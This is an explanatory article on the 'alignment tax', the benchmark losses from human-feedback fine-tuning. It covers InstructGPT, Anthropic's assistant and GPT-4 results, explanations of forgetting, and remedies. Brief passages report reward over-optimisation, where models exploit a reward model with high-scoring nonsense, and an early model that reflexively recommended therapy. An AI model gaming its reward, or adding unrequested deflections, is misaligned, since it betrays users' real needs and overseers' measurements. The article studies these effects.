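# Reversal of the alignment tax from human-feedback fine-tuning

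## What is the alignment tax, and how does human-feedback training work?

An alignment tax is the ability a language model loses when its developers train it to behave as people want. AI safety researchers also use the phrase more broadly. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of their discussion, defines it as any disadvantage of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one, including extra developer time and computing power. The earliest use Wiktionary cites is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who attributed the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

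In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on human preferences and found that its scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this drop an "alignment tax". Four years later, the same broad stage of training is credited with many of the largest gains in what models can do. Part of the explanation is that the stage includes several kinds of training, and developers have changed the mixture since 2022.

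### The training pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues called their trained models InstructGPT, and their procedure is still the standard example for explaining human-feedback training. One of their sample requests, "Write a story about a wise frog", can illustrate the procedure.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which responds to a prompt with a plausible continuation. On a web page, the next line after a writing assignment may well be another writing assignment. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. InstructGPT began a story about the frog. The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate the point, so the example doesn't show how often this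 happens. It also doesn't show whether GPT-3 could have written the story under a different prompt.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the frog request, a contractor would write a frog story, and training would make the model more likely to reply with that story. The model is still learning to predict text, but now from a small, carefully chosen collection.

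People can usually recognise a good answer faster than they can write one, so the contractors also ranked answers that the models had produced, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so the comparisons are fairly noisy.

These comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises the average of

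−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If one frog story scores 1 point above another, the reward model in effect predicts that a labeller will prefer it about 73 percent of the time; a gap of 3 points corresponds to about 95 percent.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a frog story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here and no new human labels, which means that the reward model stood in for the contractors throughout. A stand-in has flaws, and a model under enough pressure to score well will find them. For this reason the quantity to maximise includes a KL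 penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, in this case the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π_SFT(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a frog story 20 times as probable as it was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3, and the change is worthwhile only if the story's reward is at least 0.3 higher than that of the alternatives. Without such a penalty, models in reinforcement learning often end up producing nonsense that happens to score well, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But because the reference is the fine-tuned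 model, the penalty does nothing to restore an ability that supervised fine-tuning has already damaged. In its final recipe, OpenAI also mixed some pretraining text into this step to limit the loss of abilities.

Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning used 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining.

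### Human feedback, preference tuning and checkable answers

Developers call the stage after pretraining "post-training", and people often call all of it "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Casper and colleagues use a narrower definition of RLHF, which is more useful here. It includes only methods that combine three processes: collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

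Preference tuning, best known in the form of DPO (direct preference optimisation), uses human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, such as a preferred and a rejected frog story. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, except that β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) replaces the reward, where π_ref is a frozen reference copy of the model. Training therefore makes the preferred story more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference copy. Preference tuning usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model produces them.

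Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the human judgement with an automatic check. If the prompt is a word problem about how many flies a frog eats in a week at 12 a day, a program can compare the model's answer with 84. A program can also check computer code by running it against a set of tests. The method doesn't work for qualities that a program can't check, such as whether a frog is wise.

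This difference matters when working out which method improved a model. A labeller's preference for one frog story over another carries almost no information about arithmetic, so there is no strong reason to expect better arithmetic from it. There is more reason to expect it from a reward for correct sums. A released model may have gone through supervised fine-tuning and all three of these methods, in which case comparing it with its base model shows only their combined effect. The model can improve overall even if human feedback caused a loss, as long as the other training more than made up for it.

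### Measuring the tax

The definition itself is a subtraction:

alignment tax = score before training − score after training

A positive result is a loss and a negative result is a gain. Jan Leike, who helped lead the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, uses the same comparison in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write it as a formula in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, with the pretrained model as the "before". But they ran their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already post-trained them. They therefore measure the tax from a further round of safety training, which may differ from the tax from the first.

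Comparing the right two models also requires choosing how to prompt them. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only the task, such as a request for a frog story. In few-shot testing, it also contains a few worked examples, such as two finished frog stories before the request for a third. A base model may need those examples to infer that an answer should come next, while a post-trained model mostly does not. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. An invented case shows how much elicitation can affect scores, given here as percentages of correct answers.

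| Invented test | Base, zero-shot | Trained, zero-shot | Tax, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | Trained, few-shot | Tax, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 40 | 65 | −25 | 70 | 66 | +4 |
| Word problems | 20 | 50 | −30 | 45 | 52 | −7 |

On the reading questions, the trained model scores 25 points higher than the base model when the prompt contains no examples (zero-shot), but 4 points lower when it contains a few (few-shot). The base model already had the reading ability but needed examples to use it. On the word problems, the trained model scores higher with both kinds of prompt, so whether training appears to help or hurt also depends on the test.

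After post-training, real models can also score lower by one method of testing and higher by another. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested grammar in 101 languages with pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection. One method checks whether the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability, and another asks the model which sentence is correct. By the first method, post-training lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 84.17 to 79.46 percent, a tax of 4.71 points. By the second, the score rose from 73.17 to 74.02 percent, a gain of 0.85 points. Meta's Llama 3 8B lost 1.69 points by the first method and gained 2.80 by the second.

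Gemma's gain of 0.85 points could be noise, because the sampling error on each figure can reach half a point. Llama's gain is too large for that, but it only brought the model to 57 percent on a test where guessing yields 50. The largest models from the other four families lost points by both methods. Scores also depended on the prompt. Adding one introductory sentence in the language of the test raised the Gemma base model to 86.21 and the post-trained one to 81.63. The measured tax would be 6.8 points if only the base model received that sentence, and 2.5 if only the post-trained model did.

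A prompt can impose an alignment tax without any training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave models of many sizes a prompt containing 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in all, to make them act as helpful assistants. Small models typically did worse on language and coding tests with this prompt, presumably because they handled its length poorly. Large models did about as well with or without it.

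### Why a cost would matter

Developers can choose whether to align a model, and they have a reason not to if alignment makes it less capable. When Ouyang and colleagues reported the alignment tax, they argued that a technique that reduces ability too much may never be adopted, and that people will keep using the unaligned model that does better on the tasks they care about. Leike applies this argument to competition between companies. If two companies start from equally capable base models and alignment makes one company's model perform worse, its customers can move to the other. He thinks that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive where switching is easy. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He notes that the products differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

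He counts development cost and time as well as lost performance. His rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, and the first run through the pipeline took about nine months.

The argument is weaker in some settings. An AI system that does alignment research inside a laboratory doesn't compete for customers, and Leike thinks that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable there. Where the tax is negative, developers have an incentive to adopt the alignment method. Base models are awkward to use, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. Where the tax is positive, Christiano distinguishes between persuading or coordinating developers to accept it and finding methods that reduce it, according to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry.

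Researchers still weigh lost performance when deciding whether to use an alignment method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), on a method that intervenes during pretraining, reports that average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points and judges this no obvious reason to forgo the method. That may be right, but benchmark points are an awkward unit for the decision. Leike prefers to measure the extra computation the aligned model needs to match the old performance. By that measure, a model that always needs two attempts has a tax of 100 percent. Depending on the task, making up a loss of 3 points could take little extra computation or a great deal.

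In 2023, Casper and colleagues published the field's main catalogue of problems with human-feedback training, which did not list lost ability as a separate problem. They did list lost variety, which they called mode collapse, and in the same entry mentioned GPT-4's poorer calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and a narrowed range of political views. They rated the problem tractable because other forms of reinforcement learning could aim for varied answers where variety is desirable.

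### What may have become of the tax

The drop in performance that OpenAI measured in 2022 may have disappeared because developers learned to train on preferences without causing it. If so, comparing the same model just before and just after human-feedback training should show no drop. Alternatively, human-feedback training may still lower performance, but other training may more than make up for it, so that the released model beats its base model. The loss may also have shifted to properties that ordinary test scores don't measure, such as calibration or variety; *The Alignment Tax* (2026) applies the term to answers that have become too similar. Finally, changes in testing may have hidden the drop, through more favorable prompts, different benchmarks, or averages in which gains on some tasks offset losses on others. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model.

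## What did the first measurements find?

In 2022 OpenAI measured a loss in test performance from human-feedback training, while the AI company Anthropic measured a gain. A year later OpenAI reported that the same kind of training had hardly changed the average exam score of GPT-4, a much stronger model. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the companies trained their models differently, chose different tests and put different amounts of help in the prompt.

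### InstructGPT's losses

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and ran each model on a set of public language tests. They singled out four on which scores fell. SQuADv2 consists of questions about a passage, including some that can't be answered from the passage. DROP also has questions about a passage, but answering them takes some counting, comparison or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a short description. The fourth test is translation from French into English.

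HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct choices. Translation scores use BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation. SQuADv2 and DROP use F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, so extra words lower the score even when the answer is right. For example, one DROP passage lists the ages of a city's residents, and the question is which age group had the second most people. The expected answer is "25 to 44". The reply "The second largest group was 25 to 44" is correct, but it would score about 55 out of 100 because only three of its eight words match.

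The table below shows the few-shot scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with a negative tax meaning a gain in score. The prompts contained four example passages with answered questions for SQuADv2 and DROP, and 15 examples for the other two tests.

| Few-shot test | GPT-3 | Human feedback | Human feedback with pretraining text | Tax without the text | Tax with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
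| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 17.80 | −0.18 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 7.49 | 1.93 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 13.35 | 3.17 |

Human-feedback training without the pretraining text lowered the SQuADv2 score by about a quarter and the translation score by a third. After this training, the largest model scored lower on both tests than the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, a base model less than a hundredth of its size. With the same prompts, the smaller model scored 58.86 on SQuADv2 and 31.37 on translation.

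For InstructGPT, OpenAI adopted a recipe that mixes pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the lost performance. The loss on SQuADv2 disappeared, the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, and smaller losses remained on DROP and translation. Ouyang and colleagues write that this version still lags behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2. That fits their zero-shot scores, but their few-shot scores are about even. The two models are level at 175 billion parameters, and the mixed version is half a point behind at 1.3 billion and 1.5 points ahead at 6 billion.

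| Zero-shot test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Human feedback | Human feedback with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

With zero-shot prompts, the mixed version trails GPT-3 by 4.45 points on SQuADv2, 12.30 on DROP and 4.64 on translation. This is a little surprising, since a base model usually needs worked examples more than a fine-tuned one does. Part of the reason may be that the prompts were already clearly structured. A DROP prompt labelled the passage and the question and ended with "Answer:", which is enough to cue a base model to give a short answer. A model trained to write helpful replies may give a longer one and lose F1 points.

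The DROP scores after supervised fine-tuning support this explanation. Training the model to imitate the contractors' answers lowered its zero-shot score from 27.53 to 15.79, before any training on human preferences. With worked examples in the prompt, the same fine-tuned model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3's 35.27, so it could evidently still do the task once the examples showed what an answer should look like. This explanation can't fully account for the result of the model trained on human feedback without pretraining text, which stayed 7.49 points below GPT-3 even with the examples.

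Reinforcement learning started from a different fine-tuned model than the one in the table, so the difference between the fine-tuned and human-feedback columns cannot be attributed to human feedback alone. The model in the table had gone through the contractors' answers 16 times, while the starting model had gone through them only twice, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in.

The closest to a proper before-and-after comparison is a side experiment in which Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice the usual time, using reinforcement learning with pretraining text mixed in. The model started above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 and ended slightly below it on both. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered these scores even with the pretraining text, but not by much at that size.

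Without the pretraining text, the few-shot tax was largest in the largest model on all four tests. The translation loss was 9.72 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 5.53 at 6 billion and 13.35 at 175 billion. Anthropic soon reported the opposite relation between model size and tax.

### What improved

Scores rose on RTE, a set of 277 yes-or-no questions about whether a passage supports a conclusion. Given worked examples, the largest GPT-3 answered 61.4 percent correctly, the model trained on human feedback alone 71.1 percent, and the version also trained on pretraining text 76.5 percent. The version with pretraining text answered 42 more questions correctly than GPT-3, too many to put down to chance. Scores for judging whether a film review is positive or negative stayed close to 94 percent. On a set of 104 pronoun puzzles, the model trained on human feedback alone gave 15 fewer correct answers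 than GPT-3, and the version with pretraining text gave one fewer.

The most striking gain was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Using an automatic grader, Ouyang and colleagues found that the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25.1 percent for GPT-3 to 75.2 percent after human feedback alone, and to 68.9 percent with the pretraining text. In their acknowledgements, they thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, for pointing out that the automatic grading overstated the gain. When humans graded the answers, the improvements were statistically significant but small, and the smallest InstructGPT scored slightly below GPT-3 of the same size.

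The improvement in ordinary use was obvious. The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

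GPT-3 was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers therefore also tested it with a prompt that contained examples of instructions and good answers. Two of them each spent an hour trying to write the best prompt, then used the reward model to choose the winner. InstructGPT still won 71 percent of the time, though more time spent on the prompt might have narrowed the gap further.

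The result also held up in two checks for bias in the researchers' favour. Most of the test prompts were ones that customers had written for an earlier version of InstructGPT, but preferences were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models much as the first group had.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two broad, public collections of language tasks with instructions. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time. They liked InstructGPT about equally well whether it was trained with or without the pretraining text, although the version without it had lost a third of its translation score. OpenAI could therefore remove most of the measured tax with almost no loss in preference, but the tax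 was also hardly detectable from the contractors' choices.

### Anthropic's results by model size

Anthropic began with a gentler method. In 2021, Askell and colleagues tried a behaviour prompt made up of sample conversations. Its effect depended on model size, most clearly in coding. On two tests in which a model completes a Python function from its description, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

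However, the gain in the large models may not come from the sample conversations. Whenever Askell and colleagues used the prompt, they also presented each problem as a request in a conversation and wrote the start of the assistant's reply, in which the assistant told the user that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. That statement alone could make a language model more likely to write working code.

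The behaviour prompt caused a small alignment tax at every model size on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Changing the formatting of the passages affected scores far more than the prompt did, which is some reason to give little weight to a small difference on a single test. Askell and colleagues cautioned that stronger interventions than a prompt might still reduce performance.

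The next year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a stronger intervention in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The researchers trained the reward model on both sets of choices.

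Bai and colleagues compared models trained with human feedback with their base models on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language, including HellaSwag and Lambada. They described the tax on small models as severe. With no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), the trained models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models on every test except TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The researchers called this an "alignment bonus". With worked examples in the prompt, the large trained models scored about the same as their base models.

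A gain that appears only when the prompt has no examples looks more like elicitation of existing ability than new ability. Human feedback had replaced only some of the help that examples give. Bai and colleagues suggest that a truly helpful model should do as well from an instruction as an unaligned model does from examples, but write that their models were very far from this. On TruthfulQA, training closed a bit less than half of the gap.

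Their coding experiment gave a similar result. They took models that had received extra training on Python code and gave them the usual human-feedback training, which contained almost no code. This made small models worse at writing functions and large ones better. The 52-billion-parameter model improved at every number of attempts they tried, from one to 100 per problem, with a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed its tests. But the improvement was modest, and putting a couple of code examples in the base model's prompt worked slightly better than the training. When the prompt contained faulty code, the trained model had no advantage.

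Bai and colleagues also reported that alignment training combined well with learning to summarise. Their evidence was that the reward model rated summaries as accurately after mixed training as after training on summaries alone. They didn't test whether the language model wrote equally good summaries.

Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at roughly 10 billion parameters and argue that larger models learn new behaviour from less data and forget less of what they knew. This is plausible, but it is unclear how far the relation with size generalises, because their experiment favoured large models in two ways. First, almost all of the human feedback was about replies from 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write replies of a kind that the reward model has rarely seen, so their rewards are less reliable, and several of the smaller training runs were unstable. This could have directly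 caused some of the tax in small models. Second, the multiple-choice tests listed the options in the prompt, which tends to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. This format affects the base models too, so it distorts the scores more than the tax.

The seven tests also couldn't detect one drawback that Bai and colleagues found. When workers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred models trained only to be helpful to models trained to be both helpful and harmless. Earlier in the project, many models had recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and a model that did this could still score well on HellaSwag.

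### Why the two laboratories disagreed

The two experiments differed in nearly every part of the recipe.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Seven sizes, 13 million to 52 billion |
| Stage before reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers | Imitation of a 52-billion-parameter model under the behaviour prompt |
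| Pretraining text during reinforcement learning | Only in the mixed version | None |
| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Parameters of the reward model | 6 billion | Up to 52 billion |
| Main aim of the feedback | Helpfulness | Helpfulness and harmlessness |

Size alone can't explain the disagreement. OpenAI's largest model had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's, and without the pretraining text it lost more performance than OpenAI's smaller models did. The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, is no better an explanation. Anthropic's penalty was a twentieth as strong as OpenAI's, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was unnecessary.

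The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results. In the three tests with OpenAI's largest losses, the model has to write an answer, and its wording affects the score. Most of Anthropic's tests only require the model to choose between given options. TriviaQA, the one on which Anthropic's large models failed to improve, requires the model to supply its own answer. If human feedback mostly changes how a model phrases its answers, it would produce roughly this pattern, and part of OpenAI's alignment tax would be a penalty for style.

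The HellaSwag results are harder to explain, because both laboratories used this test and it only requires choosing an answer. OpenAI's largest model lost 3.8 points zero-shot after human-feedback training without pretraining text, while Anthropic's two largest models gained. The more likely cause is OpenAI's supervised stage, which trained the model to imitate contractors' answers and which Anthropic did not have. On the few-shot version, GPT-3 scored 79.1 percent, OpenAI's model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 74.1, and the human-feedback model scored 75.9. Supervised fine-tuning alone could therefore cause a loss at least as large as the one after human feedback. The comparison is weakened because the supervised-only model was trained on 16 passes through the contractors' answers, while the human-feedback model started from one trained on only two.

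Testing these explanations would require changing one part of the training method at a time, and neither laboratory did much of that. The exception is OpenAI's comparison with and without pretraining text. Both versions had the same starting point and reward model, so the 17.98-point recovery on SQuADv2 is good evidence that the added text prevented the loss. Anthropic had no version with a supervised stage or pretraining text, so its results can't show whether either would have helped its small models or held back its large ones.

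### GPT-4's exam scores

The next comparison used a far more capable model, GPT-4. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested it on the multiple-choice sections of a range of professional and academic exams before and after post-training. Its average score rose from 73.7 to 74.0 percent, a tax of −0.3 points. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining and that human feedback did not significantly affect it.

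Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. SAT Math fell from 91.4 to 86.2 percent, while the quantitative section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, rose from 57.5 to 67.5 percent. Chance is a simpler explanation than the same training making the model worse at school mathematics and better at a similar graduate admissions test. The percentages are consistent with 58 SAT questions and 40 GRE questions, which would mean GPT-4 got three fewer answers right on the SAT and four more on the GRE. The model also wrote out an explanation before choosing each answer, with some randomness in the wording. A second run could easily have changed a few answers, so these two exams are weak evidence of either a loss or a gain in mathematics.

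The prompts contained worked examples with model explanations. The similar average scores therefore agree with Anthropic's few-shot result for large models, but they give little indication of how the two versions of GPT-4 would have compared without those examples. OpenAI found a large improvement on TruthfulQA after post-training, though it had not checked whether the human-feedback data contained questions from the test. It also found that post-training worsened the model's calibration, which an exam average doesn't measure.

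The exam comparison is less informative about human feedback than the InstructGPT experiments were, even though GPT-4 was a better model. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method, and it published no version of the model with a single part of the training removed. Outsiders can't tell whether human feedback left performance intact or whether another part of the training, such as added pretraining text, made up for a loss. They also can't check whether the tax remained on the tests that had shown it a year earlier. OpenAI's table of standard benchmarks includes DROP and HellaSwag, but it gives GPT-4 scores only for the base model.

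## Why does fine-tuning lower some scores, and what prevents it?

A language model uses the same weights to translate French, answer questions about a passage and write stories, so training that improves one of these abilities can make another worse. Machine-learning researchers call it forgetting when a model, after training, gets questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. The alignment tax on test scores is a case of forgetting, and it has several possible causes. Training may damage the ability itself, or leave it intact but change how the model interprets a prompt. It may also optimize so strongly for high rewards that other abilities get worse.

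### Damage to shared weights

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that changes in a small image classifier's answers predicted forgetting better than changes in its weights. If fine-tuning caused forgetting simply by overwriting weights that other abilities depend on, the models whose weights changed most should forget most. The classifier was pretrained to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise clothing, then trained further on digits alone and tested for how much it had forgotten about clothing. Three measures of weight change explained between 34 and 58 percent of the variation in forgetting. KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is also the basis of the KL penalty, was used to measure how far the model's answers about digits had moved, and it explained 96 percent. In experiments with language models, it explained 71 percent.

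The size of the weight change is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, propose a theory of which changes do harm. It covers losses from supervised fine-tuning and starts from a shortage of space. At each step, a model's internal state is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, but the model has to represent many more features than that, such as "this is a number" or "this is about currency". It does so by giving each feature a direction in the space of internal states and keeping the directions nearly at right angles. When the model reads off the strength of feature i, it gets

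aᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼ (fᵢ · fⱼ)

where aᵢ is the feature's true strength, f is a feature's direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. Pretraining text is so varied that two given features are rarely active together, so the interference is usually small.

Fine-tuning data is narrower than pretraining data. Suppose a company trains a model on arithmetic problems about money. The features for numbers and currency are almost always active together, so one merged direction works as well as two on the training data and frees up space. The model then reads a passage about the ages of a city's residents, which should activate only the number feature. The merged direction turns this into half a unit of "number" and half a unit of "currency". If the false currency signal raises a wrong token's score relative to the right token's by more than the right token's lead, the answer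 changes.

Chen, Zhu and Wang tested a remedy based on this theory, a penalty called AEGIS that discourages training from reducing the right token's lead over its competitors. After they fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, they counted the cases in general tests where a competitor had newly overtaken the right token. The penalty reduced these from 2.32 million to 1.55 million. This gives the theory only limited support and isn't direct evidence that features merged, because a penalty that protects the lead should reduce such cases whatever caused them. The counts may also be unreliable, since the reported totals before and after training don't match the numbers of new and corrected errors.

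### Answering a different task

Scores may also fall because a model stops using an ability it still has. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this idea to a 2024 paper by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan. On this account, a pretrained model has learned a mixture of tasks and must infer from the prompt which one to perform. Fine-tuning can lead it to infer the wrong one, and a carefully chosen prompt can restore the old performance. *Retaining by Doing* also cites two studies in which a little retraining revived lost abilities, which would be surprising if the first round of training had erased them.

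InstructGPT's DROP scores fit this explanation, since adding worked examples to the prompt removed most of the loss from supervised fine-tuning. Without examples, the loss was 4.4, 6.7 and 11.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. With them, the smallest model lost 1.6 points and the other two gained slightly. But models trained on human feedback without pretraining text still had large losses even with examples, and misread prompts can't fully explain those.

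### Over-optimised reward

The reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, so optimizing too much for its scores can produce answers that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied β, the strength of the KL penalty. Contractors rated models highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02. Ratings were poor without any penalty and also when β was 2, presumably because so strong a penalty left the model little room to learn.

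That experiment measured how much people liked the answers. The main evidence on test scores comes from Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations. They then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness by rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on those before writing the next batch. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

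The late fall in common-sense scores looks like the result of optimising the reward too far. But longer training also allows more ordinary damage to shared weights, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Over-optimisation clearly makes answers worse, but how much it contributes to the alignment tax is uncertain.

### InstructGPT's combined objective

OpenAI's remedy was to add a third term to the reinforcement-learning objective. Training maximises

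E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

where E stands for an average. The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's own answers y, and it contains the usual reward and KL penalty. The second average, which is the new term, is over passages z of pretraining text, and log π(z) is higher the more probable the model finds the passage. If training halves the probability of a token in the passage, that token's contribution falls by about 0.69. The coefficient γ sets how much this matters, and setting it to zero gives human-feedback training without pretraining text.

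Ouyang and colleagues found that setting γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, to 20 or more reversed their 1.3-billion-parameter model's drops in score on the reading tests SQuADv2 and DROP. The reward fell somewhat as γ rose, but human ratings hardly changed. A single value, 27.8, worked well for models from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

OpenAI then set γ to zero and tried to get the same result from the KL penalty, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at β = 2, 100 times the default, the scores on the two reading tests did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results. OpenAI ran this comparison only on the smallest model, so the penalty might work better at larger sizes.

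The two terms probably differ in effect because they apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the models only on answers to customers' prompts, so a model can stay close to GPT-3 there and still drift from it on French sentences or newspaper passages, which the pretraining text covers directly. Supervised fine-tuning probably didn't cause this loss, since in OpenAI's longer run at the same size the model still scored higher than GPT-3 on both tests when reinforcement learning began.

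This result is in some tension with *RL's Razor*, which found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well. *RL's Razor* cites InstructGPT as a case where the KL penalty reduced forgetting, but the InstructGPT experiment supports at most a partial effect. KL divergence can predict forgetting across ordinary training runs even if penalizing it does little to prevent forgetting. Under a heavy penalty, KL divergence on the new task may stay low while the model changes elsewhere.

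For supervised fine-tuning, a KL penalty has a more basic drawback, which is that it preserves old behaviour by reducing what the model learns from the examples. Chen, Zhu and Wang calculate that the trained model's output is roughly a weighted average of the example answer and the reference model's old behaviour, with weights 1/(1 + β) and β/(1 + β). At β = 0.25, the example gets 80 percent and the old behaviour 20 percent.

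The amount of pretraining text OpenAI chose doubled the time reinforcement learning took. With half as much, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on.

### Averaging the weights

Lin and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs no pretraining text, which most developers outside the original laboratory don't have. The best simple method they found was to average the model's weights from before and after preference training:

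θ_avg = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

Here θ₀ is the full set of weights before that training, θ is the set after it, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.20 before and 0.30 after, α = 0.4 gives 0.24. Averaging requires no further training, and a developer can try many values of α on the same pair of models.

A lower α preserves more of the old test performance but lowers the reward. Lin and colleagues found the same trade-off with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, and training that updates only a small set of added weights. For a given reward, averaging usually preserved more test performance than nearly all the alternatives.

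They propose that averaging helps because different tasks share low-level features, such as representations of words, and averaging gives the model a more varied set of them. In support of this, averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the test scores. They then chose a separate α for each part of the network, which improved the trade-off further, including on the larger model Mistral-7B.

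Lin and colleagues also tried mixing in pretraining text. It did worse than averaging on two of three groups of tests, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Mixing may have worked better for OpenAI because Lin and colleagues used too little pretraining text. They used only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, and OpenAI had found that too little didn't protect the model reliably. The baselines also differ. Lin and colleagues measured the tax from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so their figures leave out any loss from that stage.

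### Imitation and a model's own samples

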